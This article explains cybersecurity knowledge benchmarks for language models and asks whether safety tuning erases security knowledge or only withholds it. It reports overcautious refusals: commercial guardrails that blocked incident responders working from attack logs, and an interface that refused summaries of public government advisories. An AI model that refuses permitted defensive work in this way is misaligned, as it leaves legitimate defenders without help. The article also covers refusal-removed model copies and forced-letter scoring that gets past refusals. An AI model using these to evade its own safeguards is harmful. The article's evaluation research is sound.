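# Cybersecurity Knowledge Tests for Language Models, and Whether the Knowledge Survives Safety Tuning

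## Knowledge, refusal and the versions of a model

A cybersecurity knowledge test for language models, such as CyberMetric, is a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with one correct answer. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, like the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. With four options per question, guessing alone earns about 25%, called the chance level.

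Testers use the scores to rank different models and to compare versions of the same model, but comparisons between versions are harder to interpret. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, including many that look like hacking. If the version with that training gets fewer security questions right than the version without it, the training may have damaged the model's knowledge, or the model may still have the knowledge but refuse to answer. The difference may also have nothing to do with safety and come from the way each version formats its replies.

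### From base model to altered copies

Every version starts from the same place. A developer takes a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random, and trains it on a very large collection of text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the loss

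$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nobody has to mark which sentences contain facts. A model that has picked up that encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443 simply predicts better on pages that mention it.

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. If it is given a question about subnet masks, it may answer, or it may continue with four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

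Instruction tuning changes that. Developers show the model requests paired with good responses and train it on them with the same next-token loss. This step updates all the parameters, Barolo notes, so there is no separate compartment for manners that leaves the facts alone. Preference tuning usually follows. Developers collect a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$, and train the model to widen the gap

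$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

an objective that *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of base models, describes as common to several of these methods.

Refusal training mostly happens in these same steps. Developers add prompts that the model should turn down, along with example refusals, and in preference pairs they mark the refusal as better than the compliant answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, reports that most of the change in refusal behaviour occurs during instruction tuning.

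*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the full training recipe, including the data and the models from every stage. For the smaller of its two reasoning models, the first tuning stage used 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642, about 4%, came from safety collections. The rest covered mathematics, code, chat and other subjects. Comparing that base model with its tuned version therefore measures the effect of about two million other prompts along with the safety ones. The base model isn't a perfectly clean starting point either, because its developers deliberately included some instruction examples in the later part of base training. Training time gives a rough idea of where the knowledge comes from. Base training of the larger model took about 47 days, and all the tuning of its reasoning version took about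 9.

Some safety tuning teaches a model to limit what it says rather than refuse outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older practice at OpenAI as a choice between full compliance and refusal, depending on what the user seems to intend. They argue that this works badly for cybersecurity, because a general answer to a security question can be harmless where a detailed one is not. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards each response by the product $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets no reward, while a safe overview gets some. After such training a model may withhold details without refusing, and a tester who counts only refusals will miss this.

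Two more versions are made by deliberately altering a model. A refusal-removed version is a copy that someone has changed so that it declines less often, with the aim of leaving everything else the same. This requires access to the model's parameters, or weights, so most of these copies come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares such copies with the original models. It does not present the comparison as a perfectly isolated test of safety tuning, because the alteration may also have changed other things about the model.

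Developers of an unlearned version try to remove the model's knowledge rather than its willingness to answer. Researchers often measure unlearning with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) counts a lower WMDP score as stronger removal and uses a second test after further training to check whether the knowledge returns. Without the second test, a model that had only learned to avoid the right answers would look the same as one that no longer knew them.

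### Three ways to fail one question

A test might include a harmless question, such as what a subnet mask does. Part of a device's network address, say 192.168.1.20, identifies the network and the rest identifies the device. The mask marks where the network part ends. With the mask 255.255.255.0, the first three numbers identify the network and the 20 identifies the device. The test might offer four options: the mask encrypts traffic (A), separates the network part of an address from the device part (B), translates website names into addresses (C) or blocks unknown senders (D). The correct answer is B.

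A model may fail because it lacks the fact. It picks D or, if the tester leaves out the options, confidently writes that the mask hides a computer from attackers. If it guesses evenly, it will still pick the correct answer, B, a quarter of the time, so a single right answer is weak evidence that it has learned the fact.

A model may also know the fact and decline to give it. Subnets come up in requests to scan a network for targets, so an overcautious model could reply to a harmless question about them that it can't assist with network attacks. Barolo lists refusals of this sort, where a legitimate request resembles something from safety training, among the known limitations of tuned models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hard refusal (a plain no), a soft refusal (a no with an explanation or a referral to a professional) and degraded assistance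 (generic guidance that avoids anything usable). One reply isn't enough to tell degraded assistance from ignorance, because "A subnet mask is an important part of network configuration" could come from a model that is holding back or from one that knows nothing more.

A model can also be marked wrong because it answers in a form the scorer cannot parse. The scorer is often a program that looks for a letter. The model may instead write "the second option" or explain subnetting correctly without giving a letter, and a base model may go on to write the next exam question. The scorer counts such items as wrong even if a human reader could see the right answer.

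Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, make the same point about security tests in general, that a failed answer may reflect missing competence, a refusal or an artefact of the task template. A single percentage mixes these together. Li and colleagues partly separate them by writing the usefulness of a response as $U = C \cdot Q$, where $C$ (coverage) records whether the response is usable and $Q$ (quality) measures how good a usable response is. On a 100-question test, a model that gives usable answers to 60 questions and gets 90% of those right has 54 correct answers, the same total as a model that answers all 100 and gets 54% right. The first model probably knows a good deal more than its total suggests.

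For the purpose of these tests, a model knows a fact if some fair way of asking brings out the right answer much more often than chance. This makes it easier to show that a model knows something than to show that it doesn't. One good format is enough to show that the knowledge is there, but a tester who finds nothing can't rule out that another wording would have worked.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

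The *erasure* hypothesis is that safety tuning destroys security knowledge. This could happen because tuning changes all the parameters, and a change made for one purpose can overwrite something else. But the training objective does not require it, since making the refusal more probable widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses even if the stored fact is unchanged.

The *withholding* hypothesis is that the knowledge survives but the model declines to state it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, ask the same question about language models' cultural knowledge, namely whether it is suppressed or erased.

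The *no-effect* hypothesis is that safety tuning changes neither a model's cybersecurity knowledge nor how the model expresses it on tests of this kind. The hypothesis covers only what these tests can detect, so safety tuning could still change the model's behavior a great deal elsewhere. For example, a model could refuse every request to write malware and still answer every exam question about how malware spreads, because nobody trained it to refuse exam questions.

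An invented example shows where the predictions differ. Suppose that before safety tuning, a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score, with four options per question, is $80 + 20 \times 0.25 = 85$. On open-ended versions of the same questions, it gets 80 right, assuming blind guesses never succeed. Safety tuning then affects 20 of the 80 questions it knew how to answer.

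| Hypothesis | Multiple-choice score after safety tuning | Open-ended answers after safety tuning | After refusals are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 70 | 60 right, 40 wrong | No recovery: 70 with options, 60 without |
| Withholding | 85 if the model still picks letters; 65 if it declines the 20 items here too | 60 right, 20 declined, 20 wrong | Recovery: 85 with options, 80 without |
| No effect | 85 | 80 right, 20 wrong | No change: 85 with options, 80 without |

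The erasure figure is the sum of the 60 answers the model knows and a quarter of the 40 it must now guess. Erasure and withholding both leave 60 correct open-ended answers, so a tester who reports only that number cannot tell them apart. To do so, the tester would need to count refusals separately or measure again after removing refusals.

If a model that would decline an open-ended question still picks a letter when it sees options, the expected score in the multiple-choice column is 85 under both withholding and no effect. An unchanged score would then be strong evidence against erasure but almost no evidence against withholding. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that a multiple-choice score can measure whether a model retrieves hazardous knowledge without measuring whether it would refuse in open-ended use.

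Real results will be harder to interpret than the table suggests. The alteration that removes refusals may damage the model, in which case a low score afterwards doesn't show that safety tuning had erased anything. If the alteration includes further training on security material, it may add knowledge, and then a higher score doesn't prove that the model had been withholding answers. Different hypotheses may also hold for different questions. Safety tuning might leave knowledge of subnet masks intact, make the model less likely to answer questions about exploits, and weaken its recall of a few rarely mentioned facts. An average over thousands of questions would hide most of these differences.

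### What depends on the answer

Defenders need to ask about attacks. Campbell and colleagues give the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which asks how an intruder stays inside a system after a restart. Someone cleaning up after a break-in would word this question the same way as someone planning one.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its security team first took the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The company said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, Fortune (2026) reported. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece for the security company Cisco Talos, is named for the time defenders lose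 in this way. The episode doesn't show what the commercial models knew, and it may not show much about what they would have said either, because a provider can block a request with a filter outside the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones, and it separates refusals by the provider's interface from refusals by the model.

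If safety tuning only withholds knowledge, a provider can restore access to it for people it trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes under which verified security specialists get fewer refusals, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If safety tuning erases knowledge, such programmes cannot restore it, and the defender needs another model or an outside source. If tests show no effect, a defender can take a published score as a fair guide to what the model has learned, but the model may still refuse to answer during an incident.

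The same question matters to people who judge the misuse risk of open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a search of one large public repository that found 3,471 entries for original models without their safety guardrails and another 8,164 for compressed copies, some of which may hold the same weights. With so many available, the refusal rate of the official release is a poor guide to what a determined user can get. If safety tuning withholds knowledge, the risk assessor should treat that knowledge as available despite the refusals. If it erases knowledge, it would offer some protection even after the refusals are removed, at least until someone trains the knowledge back in. If it does neither, the official release's own score is already a reasonable estimate for the altered copy. That score measures only knowledge, though, and a model that can correctly define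 a buffer overflow may be unable to exploit one.

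## What CyberMetric and similar tests ask

A knowledge test can detect a change in a model only if its questions cover what changed. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test general knowledge of the whole field, from cryptography to disaster recovery, in both people and models. Other tests concentrate on industrial systems, professional certificates or the stages of an attack. The choice of subject makes a large difference to scores. In studies from 2024, Mixtral-8x7B scored about 92% on a version of CyberMetric and 52% on a test of attack-related knowledge.

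### Building CyberMetric

The team began with more than 100,000 pages of text, including standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), internet technical specifications known as RFCs, research papers and publicly available books. They extracted the text from the PDFs, left out tables of contents, prefaces, pictures and references, and split the rest into pieces of 8,000 tokens. They then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write ten questions from each piece, with four possible answers per question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes from supplied text rather than from what it learned in training.

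The fixed rate of ten questions per piece kept short documents from filling the test with repetitive questions. At that rate, the 11,000 questions GPT-3.5 wrote would have come from only about 1,100 pieces, or 8.8 million tokens. A hundred thousand full pages would normally hold several times as much text, so GPT-3.5 probably wrote no questions about a good part of the collection.

Falcon-180B, a model from the Abu Dhabi institute where most of the team worked, reviewed the questions for language and relevance and removed 1.7%. People then spent over 30 hours reading the questions and removed another 2.3%, leaving 10,560. Up to this point, nobody had checked whether the answers were right. A grammar model flagged 230 questions for poor English, and Falcon searched for questions that make no sense without their source, such as those that mention "Table 6". These repairs and removals left 10,470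 questions.

To check the answers, the team asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mistral model whether they agreed with each one, and human experts reviewed every question that a model flagged. This took more than 200 hours and, after the team removed some redundant questions, left exactly 10,000. The experts found that some questions had several correct answers, others still referred to a missing chapter or table, and others were out of date. For example, one answer key listed Apache as the most popular web server, which was true in 2015, but Nginx had overtaken it by 2024. The team was also surprised to find that some of its reputable sources were wrong.

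The procedure can miss a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 if all three checking models make the same mistake, because none of them will flag the question and the experts will have no particular reason to look at it. Models that share the mistake are then marked correct. When the team ranked 25 models on 2,000 of the questions, the checkers or closely related models took the top three places. They may well have been the best models anyway, but it would have been fairer to use checkers that weren't also being ranked.

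CyberMetric comes in four sizes, with 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions. A panel of specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, verified every answer in the two smallest. Later papers disagree about whether people checked the larger ones. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) treats the 2,000-question version as verified by human evaluators. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) treats everything above 500 questions as ChatGPT output without additional human validation. Tihanyi and colleagues report that experts did review answers in the large set, but mainly those a model had flagged as doubtful.

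They estimate that 2–3% of the 10,000 questions, or 200 to 300, still have one of the faults listed above. A model that knew everything would therefore score around 97 or 98%, and small differences between high scores on the large version mean little.

The questions fall into these topics:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| NIST guidelines and RFC documents | 2,000 |
| Cryptography | 1,500 |
| Information security and its governance | 1,500 |
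| Compliance and disaster recovery | 1,500 |
| Cloud security and identity management | 1,500 |
| Network security and connected devices | 1,000 |
| Penetration testing and ethical hacking | 1,000 |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. It is the only topic in the table that focuses on attack, and it makes up a tenth of the questions.

### Two sample questions

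One question is "What is the CIDR notation equivalent for the subnet mask 255.255.248.0?" CIDR notation gives the number of binary digits in the network part of an address. Each 255 in the mask stands for eight ones, and 248 is 11111000 in binary, so the network part has 8 + 8 + 5 = 21 digits and the answer is /21. Many of the models tested in 2024 got this wrong when they had no calculator or other tool. Some may have known what CIDR notation is but made an arithmetic mistake, so a wrong answer here isn't good evidence of a gap in security knowledge.

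Another question is "What is the recommended interval for changing passwords?" For years, many guidelines required a change every 30 days. NIST now recommends a change only when there is evidence of compromise, partly because people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. Only a few models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave the new advice. Much of the text that models learn from still repeats the old rule.

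This matters when comparing versions of a model, because if the later version has seen more recent text, it may score higher on questions like the password one for reasons unrelated to safety tuning. Neither question resembles anything a developer would teach a model to refuse.

### Thirty people and 25 models

The team also gave the 80-question version to 30 volunteers recruited through their own networks and at universities, research institutions and large consulting firms. They had to answer from memory, which takes an expert 40 to 60 minutes. The team disqualified two people with no security experience, who had scored 87.5% and 83.75%, because they had used GPT-3.5. Of their wrong answers, 92% matched the model's wrong answers.

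Nine of the remaining 28 participants were beginners, who averaged 46.58%. Tihanyi and colleagues give a mean of 72.24% for the 19 experienced participants, although the individual scores they list average about 75.3%. The best participant, who held a PhD and three professional certificates, got 71 of the 80 questions right, or 88.75%.

Several models did better than that. The table shows some of the original 2024 results, in per cent. Newer models have long since passed them.

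| Model | 80 questions | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.25 | 93.40 | 91.25 | 88.89 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.25 | 93.30 | 91.00 | 88.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 92.50 | 91.80 | 91.10 | 87.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.00 | 87.30 | 88.10 | 80.30 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.25 | 76.20 | 73.05 | 71.25 |
| Llama 2-70B | 75.00 | 73.40 | 71.60 | 66.10 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.41 | 4.80 |

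GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from source text, but without that text it answered only about 80% of the large set correctly. So the test mostly measures what a model can recall, as a knowledge test should. Phi-3-mini scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so its result can't be a measure of knowledge. Its answers were probably in a format the scorer couldn't parse.

The same model's score could also vary by 3 to 4 percentage points between runs, because the models generated text partly at random. On the 80-question version, each question is worth 1.25 points.

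Most models did worse on the large set than on the small ones. The team attributes this partly to the large set's greater share of questions about recent guidelines and research. They also argue that many wrong answers in the key would have caused a larger drop, of say 30 points, whereas GPT-4o lost only about 4.5 points between the 500-question and 10,000-question sets. This rough check would expose a set full of errors but couldn't confirm an error rate as low as 2–3%.

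The team compared models with people and concluded that machines had overtaken humans on closed-book security questions. This seems right for recall over such a wide range of topics, even with so few participants, because an expert in cryptography has little reason to memorise disaster-recovery standards. The team adds that the test isn't suitable for general conclusions about intelligence or problem-solving.

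### Other knowledge tests

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) groups CyberMetric with two older tests, SecEval and SecQA. Like CyberMetric, both use questions that language models wrote from textbooks and technical documents. SecQA relies on a single book. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of AI for police responding to cyber incidents, identifies it as Tolboom's *Computer Systems Security*. A model trained heavily on this book could do very well on SecQA with little other knowledge of the field.

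SecEval covers nine areas, including web security, memory safety and penetration testing. A question may have more than one correct option, so random guessing scores less than the usual 25%.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general exam for language models covering subjects from mathematics to law. Its computer-security section includes cryptography, malware and fuzzing (feeding a program unusual input until it crashes). Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) counts 116 questions in this section, but other researchers count 100. The other 16 are probably practice and tuning items, which usually aren't scored.

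Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024) built *SecBench* from open sources and a contest in which people designed questions. They sort the questions, which are in Chinese and English, by whether they test retained knowledge or logical reasoning. The full set has 44,823 multiple-choice questions, but Jing and colleagues released only 3,000 questions in total. Cisco's researchers used only the 595 English multiple-choice questions, so an English SecBench score may rest on a small fraction of the full set.

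Two tests draw on the catalogues that defenders use to describe attacks. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) focuses on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power grids. GPT-4o wrote questions for it from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, and CWE, a public list of common weaknesses in software and hardware. Graduate students checked these questions and removed about 3% of them.

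One question is why an attacker would set up a rogue master, a device that poses as the controller of an industrial system. The right answer is that it can send legitimate control messages to the other devices. Of seven models, only ChatGPT-4 chose this answer. Bhusal and colleagues suspect that the others rejected it because the word "legitimate" sounds too harmless for an attack.

Unlike most of these tests, SECURE lets a model answer X if it doesn't know. In one part, models judge statements about vulnerabilities published after their training ended, without seeing the descriptions, so X is the only correct answer. ChatGPT-4 scored 87.9% on this part and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 8.4%. Training that makes a model more willing to decline to answer could raise this score while lowering others, so averaging all parts of SECURE would be a poor way to compare two versions of a model.

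*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tests models on cyber threat intelligence, the information about attackers and their methods that defenders collect. The multiple-choice questions draw on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack patterns called CAPEC, NIST frameworks and regulations such as the European data-protection law. In other tasks, a model must match a vulnerability to the weakness behind it, rate its severity or name the group responsible for an attack. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes item-by-item results for five models on 5,483 CTIBench items, so other researchers can see which questions two models answer differently.

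For CyberCertBench, Keppler and colleagues collected practice questions for professional certificates from websites where candidates share them, removed duplicates and checked every answer by hand. The questions cover Cisco networking, Fortinet's security products, industrial systems in general, and the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards for industrial automation. A model gets credit only if it picks all the correct options and none of the wrong ones. People tend to share exam questions that they found hard or surprising, so the set isn't a representative sample of what the certificates require. The team doesn't publish the full questions, for copyright reasons. This also makes future models less likely to learn the answers from the benchmark, although the original websites remain public.

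WMDP-Cyber is the only test in this group whose makers chose the questions for the harm the knowledge could do. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts from four stages of a cyberattack: gathering information about the target, finding a vulnerability and preparing a way to exploit it, carrying out the attack, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

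To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark aims for questions close to dangerous knowledge, which is why its name includes "proxy". A question might cover something an attacker has to learn beforehand, a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger weapon. Among components with both defensive and offensive uses, the benchmark favours those that are mainly offensive.

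Of the 1,987 questions, 1,242 (about 63%) cover the second stage, finding a vulnerability and preparing to use it, because this is often the hardest part of an attack. Only 20 cover gathering information about a target, and another 271 test background knowledge.

The table below compares the tests. SecEval's size comes from *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), and SecQA's from Tihanyi and colleagues.

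| Test | Where the questions come from | Size | Format | What it mostly covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | Standards, books and papers, through GPT-3.5 | 80 to 10,000 | Four options | Textbook and defensive facts; a tenth on penetration testing |
| SecEval | Textbooks and technical documents, through a language model | Over 2,000 | Options, sometimes several correct | Textbook facts, some attack-related |
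| SecQA | One textbook, through a language model | About 200 | Multiple choice | Textbook facts |
| SecBench | Open sources and a question-design contest | 44,823 multiple-choice, 3,087 short-answer | Multiple choice and short answers | Textbook facts and reasoning |
| SECURE | ATT&CK, CWE, vulnerability records and government advisories | 2,036 multiple-choice, 932 true/false, 1,100 other | Mixed | Attack techniques and weaknesses as defenders describe them |
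| CTIBench | Threat catalogues, frameworks and regulations | 2,500 multiple-choice, plus other tasks | Mixed | Defensive facts, including attackers' methods |
| MMLU, computer security | A general academic exam | 100 or 116 | Four options | Textbook facts |
| WMDP-Cyber | Experts, working from the stages of an attack | 1,987 | Four options | Attack-related knowledge |
| CyberCertBench | Practice questions for certificates | 437 | Options, sometimes several correct | Defensive facts: configuration and standards |

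Suryanto and colleagues also built a test, RedSage-Bench, with 30,000 multiple-choice questions on security knowledge, offensive skills and tools. Language models wrote the questions from public material, which for the offensive questions included write-ups of penetration tests and collections of hacking techniques. Language models then filtered out weak questions, and people audited random samples.

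### Why the subject of a question matters

The hypotheses about safety tuning concern knowledge it might affect. Someone writing refusal examples will include requests for malware or help breaking into a network, but has no reason to include questions about how often to change passwords or the length of a cryptographic key.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows 90% of everything in the large version of CyberMetric. Suppose also that a fifth of the 1,000 penetration-testing questions, 200 in all, concern something a developer would consider hazardous. The model knows 180 of these. Now safety tuning erases half of that knowledge, so that the model has to guess on 90 questions and still gets a quarter of them right. It loses

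$$90 \times 0.75 = 67.5$$

correct answers, and its score on 10,000 questions falls by less than 0.7 of a percentage point. The original study found that scores could vary by several points between runs of the same model. A tester would have little chance of noticing that half of the model's hazardous knowledge was gone.

A test made up entirely of attack-related questions would show the same loss clearly. If a model scores 55% on WMDP-Cyber and guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 40% of the answers, because $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. If it loses half of that knowledge, its expected score falls 15 points, to $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.40$.

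A CyberMetric score that stays stable after safety tuning is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has kept hazardous knowledge. It is much better evidence that the model has kept ordinary security knowledge, which matters to anyone who wants it to explain a standard or check a configuration.

WMDP-Cyber is an imperfect measure of what a model knows, because many of its questions also require the model to read program code, assembly (a readable form of machine instructions) or recorded network traffic. A model that knows plenty about attacks may still fail these because it reads code badly. Li, Pan and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't take a high score as proof that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps of a real attack.

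Questions about attacks don't necessarily provoke refusals, either. On RedSage-Bench, GPT-5 correctly answered 91.4% of the questions on offensive skills and 88.7% of those on general security knowledge. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 86.2% and 80.5%. A model that declined many of the offensive questions could hardly have scored this high on them. But those questions may be easier, so the scores don't prove that safety tuning has no effect on how models answer them.

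In SECURE, Google's Gemini-Pro scored 86.2% on the multiple-choice questions from ATT&CK and 87.8% on those from CWE. But when Bhusal and colleagues asked it to summarise the risks in 1,000 public security advisories, Google's interface refused 319 of the requests as potentially harmful. The US government's cybersecurity agency publishes these advisories so that companies can protect themselves. The multiple-choice scores gave no indication that the refusals would occur, though a filter outside the model may have caused some or all of them.

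The tests also leave out much of what defenders do. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* notes that they cover broad knowledge of the field and don't focus on handling an attack. A model can identify an ATT&CK technique and still give poor advice about which machine to disconnect first.

### Current scores and ceilings

Three studies from 2026 give the most recent results for most of these tests. Suryanto and colleagues tested GPT-5 and a range of open-weight models. Keppler and colleagues compared about 45 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini alongside their own MiST models, which are open-weight Alibaba models with extra training on security texts.

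The table gives the highest score in these studies for each test. The WMDP-Cyber score is the original 2024 result, which is much too old to show how current models would do.

| Test | Highest score | Model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 80 questions | 100% | Llama 3.1 405B | Keppler and colleagues |
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 95.6% | GPT-5 | Suryanto and colleagues |
| SECURE, ATT&CK questions | 95.4% | MiST-32B | Ovadia and colleagues |
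| SECURE, CWE questions | 94.1% | MiST-32B | Ovadia and colleagues |
| CyberCertBench, Cisco | 91.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Keppler and colleagues |
| MMLU, computer security | 91.0% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B | Keppler and colleagues |
| SecBench, English | 87.5% | GPT-5 | Suryanto and colleagues |
| SecEval | 83.0% | GPT-5 | Suryanto and colleagues |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 82.7% | MiST-32B | Ovadia and colleagues |
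| CyberCertBench, ISA/IEC 62443 | 81.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Keppler and colleagues |
| CyberCertBench, Fortinet products | 62.4% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 | Keppler and colleagues |
| WMDP-Cyber (2024) | 55.3% | GPT-4 | Li, Pan and colleagues |

The strongest models of late 2026 don't appear in any of these studies, so today's best scores are probably higher.

Scores on the 80-question CyberMetric have clearly reached a ceiling. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model by current standards, scored 97.5%, the same as GPT-5. Even the weakest of the 45 or so models scored 83.8%. Keppler and colleagues tried to sort each test's questions into easy, medium and hard groups, then had GPT-5 predict the group of new questions from a description. For CyberMetric-80, the predictions were worse than chance because the test had too few hard questions to form a meaningful group.

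Scores near the ceiling are a particular problem when comparing a model before and after its refusals are removed. A model that scores 97.5% on the 80-question version has missed two questions. Even if it had been withholding those answers, its score could rise by only two questions, which could easily be luck. The 500-question version is only slightly better, since GPT-5 missed 22 questions and some smaller models missed about 40. Qwen3-8B scored 88.6%, missing 57, so the test is still somewhat useful for models of this size.

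Scores on the computer-security part of MMLU have stopped rising at a lower level. Li, Pan and colleagues measured 84.5% for GPT-4 in 2024, and Ovadia and colleagues measured 86.0% for GPT-5.4-mini in 2026. Keppler and colleagues also consider this test close to saturated, although their best models still missed 9 of 100 questions. Some of the missed questions may have faulty answer keys, and others are hard, such as those about the finer points of cryptographic protocols. In an earlier study of certification exams, Keppler, Kunz and colleagues warn that MMLU questions have also leaked into training data. A model may have seen the answers, in which case its score overstates how well it would answer the same questions worded differently.

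CTIBench and SecEval leave models more room to improve. On CTIBench, a model can still gain a lot by learning more. The model behind MiST-32B scored 68.4% on the multiple-choice part before its extra training and 82.7% afterwards, well above the 76.5% that Suryanto and colleagues found for GPT-5.

Some of that gain might come from overlap between the training texts and the test, since both draw on the same public catalogues. Ovadia and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing every training sample that shared a run of 13 words with a test item. They also kept multiple-choice questions out of the training texts they generated. But they concede that paraphrased test content could have remained.

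Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. For Qwen3-8B on the CTIBench multiple-choice questions, Suryanto and colleagues report 62.8% and Ovadia and colleagues report 58.2%, even though both turned off the model's optional reasoning step. That gap of 4.6 points is as large as many of the differences people hope to find between two versions of a model.

The questions about Fortinet's products are the hardest in the table, and no model came near the 80% that such certificates typically require. The questions about industrial automation standards are also difficult, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.6%, but with only 53 questions, the difference is four answers. Keppler and colleagues also made a harder edition of CyberCertBench by removing every question that at least two of three small models could answer, which cut it from 437 questions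 to 220.

Scores on these certificate questions have plenty of room to rise or fall. But the questions cover configuring firewalls and following standards, so they don't measure much hazardous knowledge. WMDP-Cyber is better for that purpose because its questions relate to attacks and, at least in 2024, scores were far below the maximum.

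## How answers are scored and two versions of a model compared

The way a tester reads the answers determines how much a refusal or a badly formatted reply lowers a model's score. Chance also affects the score, so a comparison of two versions has to allow for both.

### Reading the answer

One scoring method never lets the model write a reply. The tester shows it the question and the options, then compares the probabilities it assigns to the four letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer:

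$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(c \mid \text{question and options}).$$

Suppose a model is about to refuse the question about subnet masks. It assigns 97% of its probability to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", and the rest to the four answer letters: 1.2% to B, 0.9% to A, 0.5% to C and 0.4% to D. The tester compares only the four letters, so they record B, the correct answer, and don't see the refusal.

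The other method lets the model write a reply, then extracts the answer letter from the text. Prompts usually specify a fixed format for the answer. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Cisco's researchers ask for the word "Answer", a colon and one letter. A program then searches the reply for such patterns, and some testers also use a second model to extract the letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in order and also sends each reply to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whose result takes priority.

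| What the model would write | Comparing letter probabilities | Extracting a written letter |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Records the most probable letter and hides the refusal | Finds no letter, so the tester must decide how to count it |
| A long explanation that ends with the right letter | Looks only at the first token, where the model may not be about to name a letter | Usually counts as right, if the program searches the whole reply |
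| "The second option" | Counts as right if B is the most probable letter | Fails with simple patterns; a model reading the reply can recover it |

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring by written answers with scoring by letter probabilities on six instruction-tuned models. With Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta, the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions. The model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letter probabilities. With Mixtral 8x7B, the methods disagreed on 9.0% of questions, and the two scores were almost the same. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more accurate, and that the position of the options affected them less. The gap between the methods was larger in models whose two answers disagreed more often.

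The same Llama model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers failed the whole subject, but its letter probabilities earned a much higher score. These models are old, but the result suggests a useful check for any pair of versions. If a model refuses in writing but still ranks the right letter first much more often than chance, it probably has the knowledge but refuses to give it.

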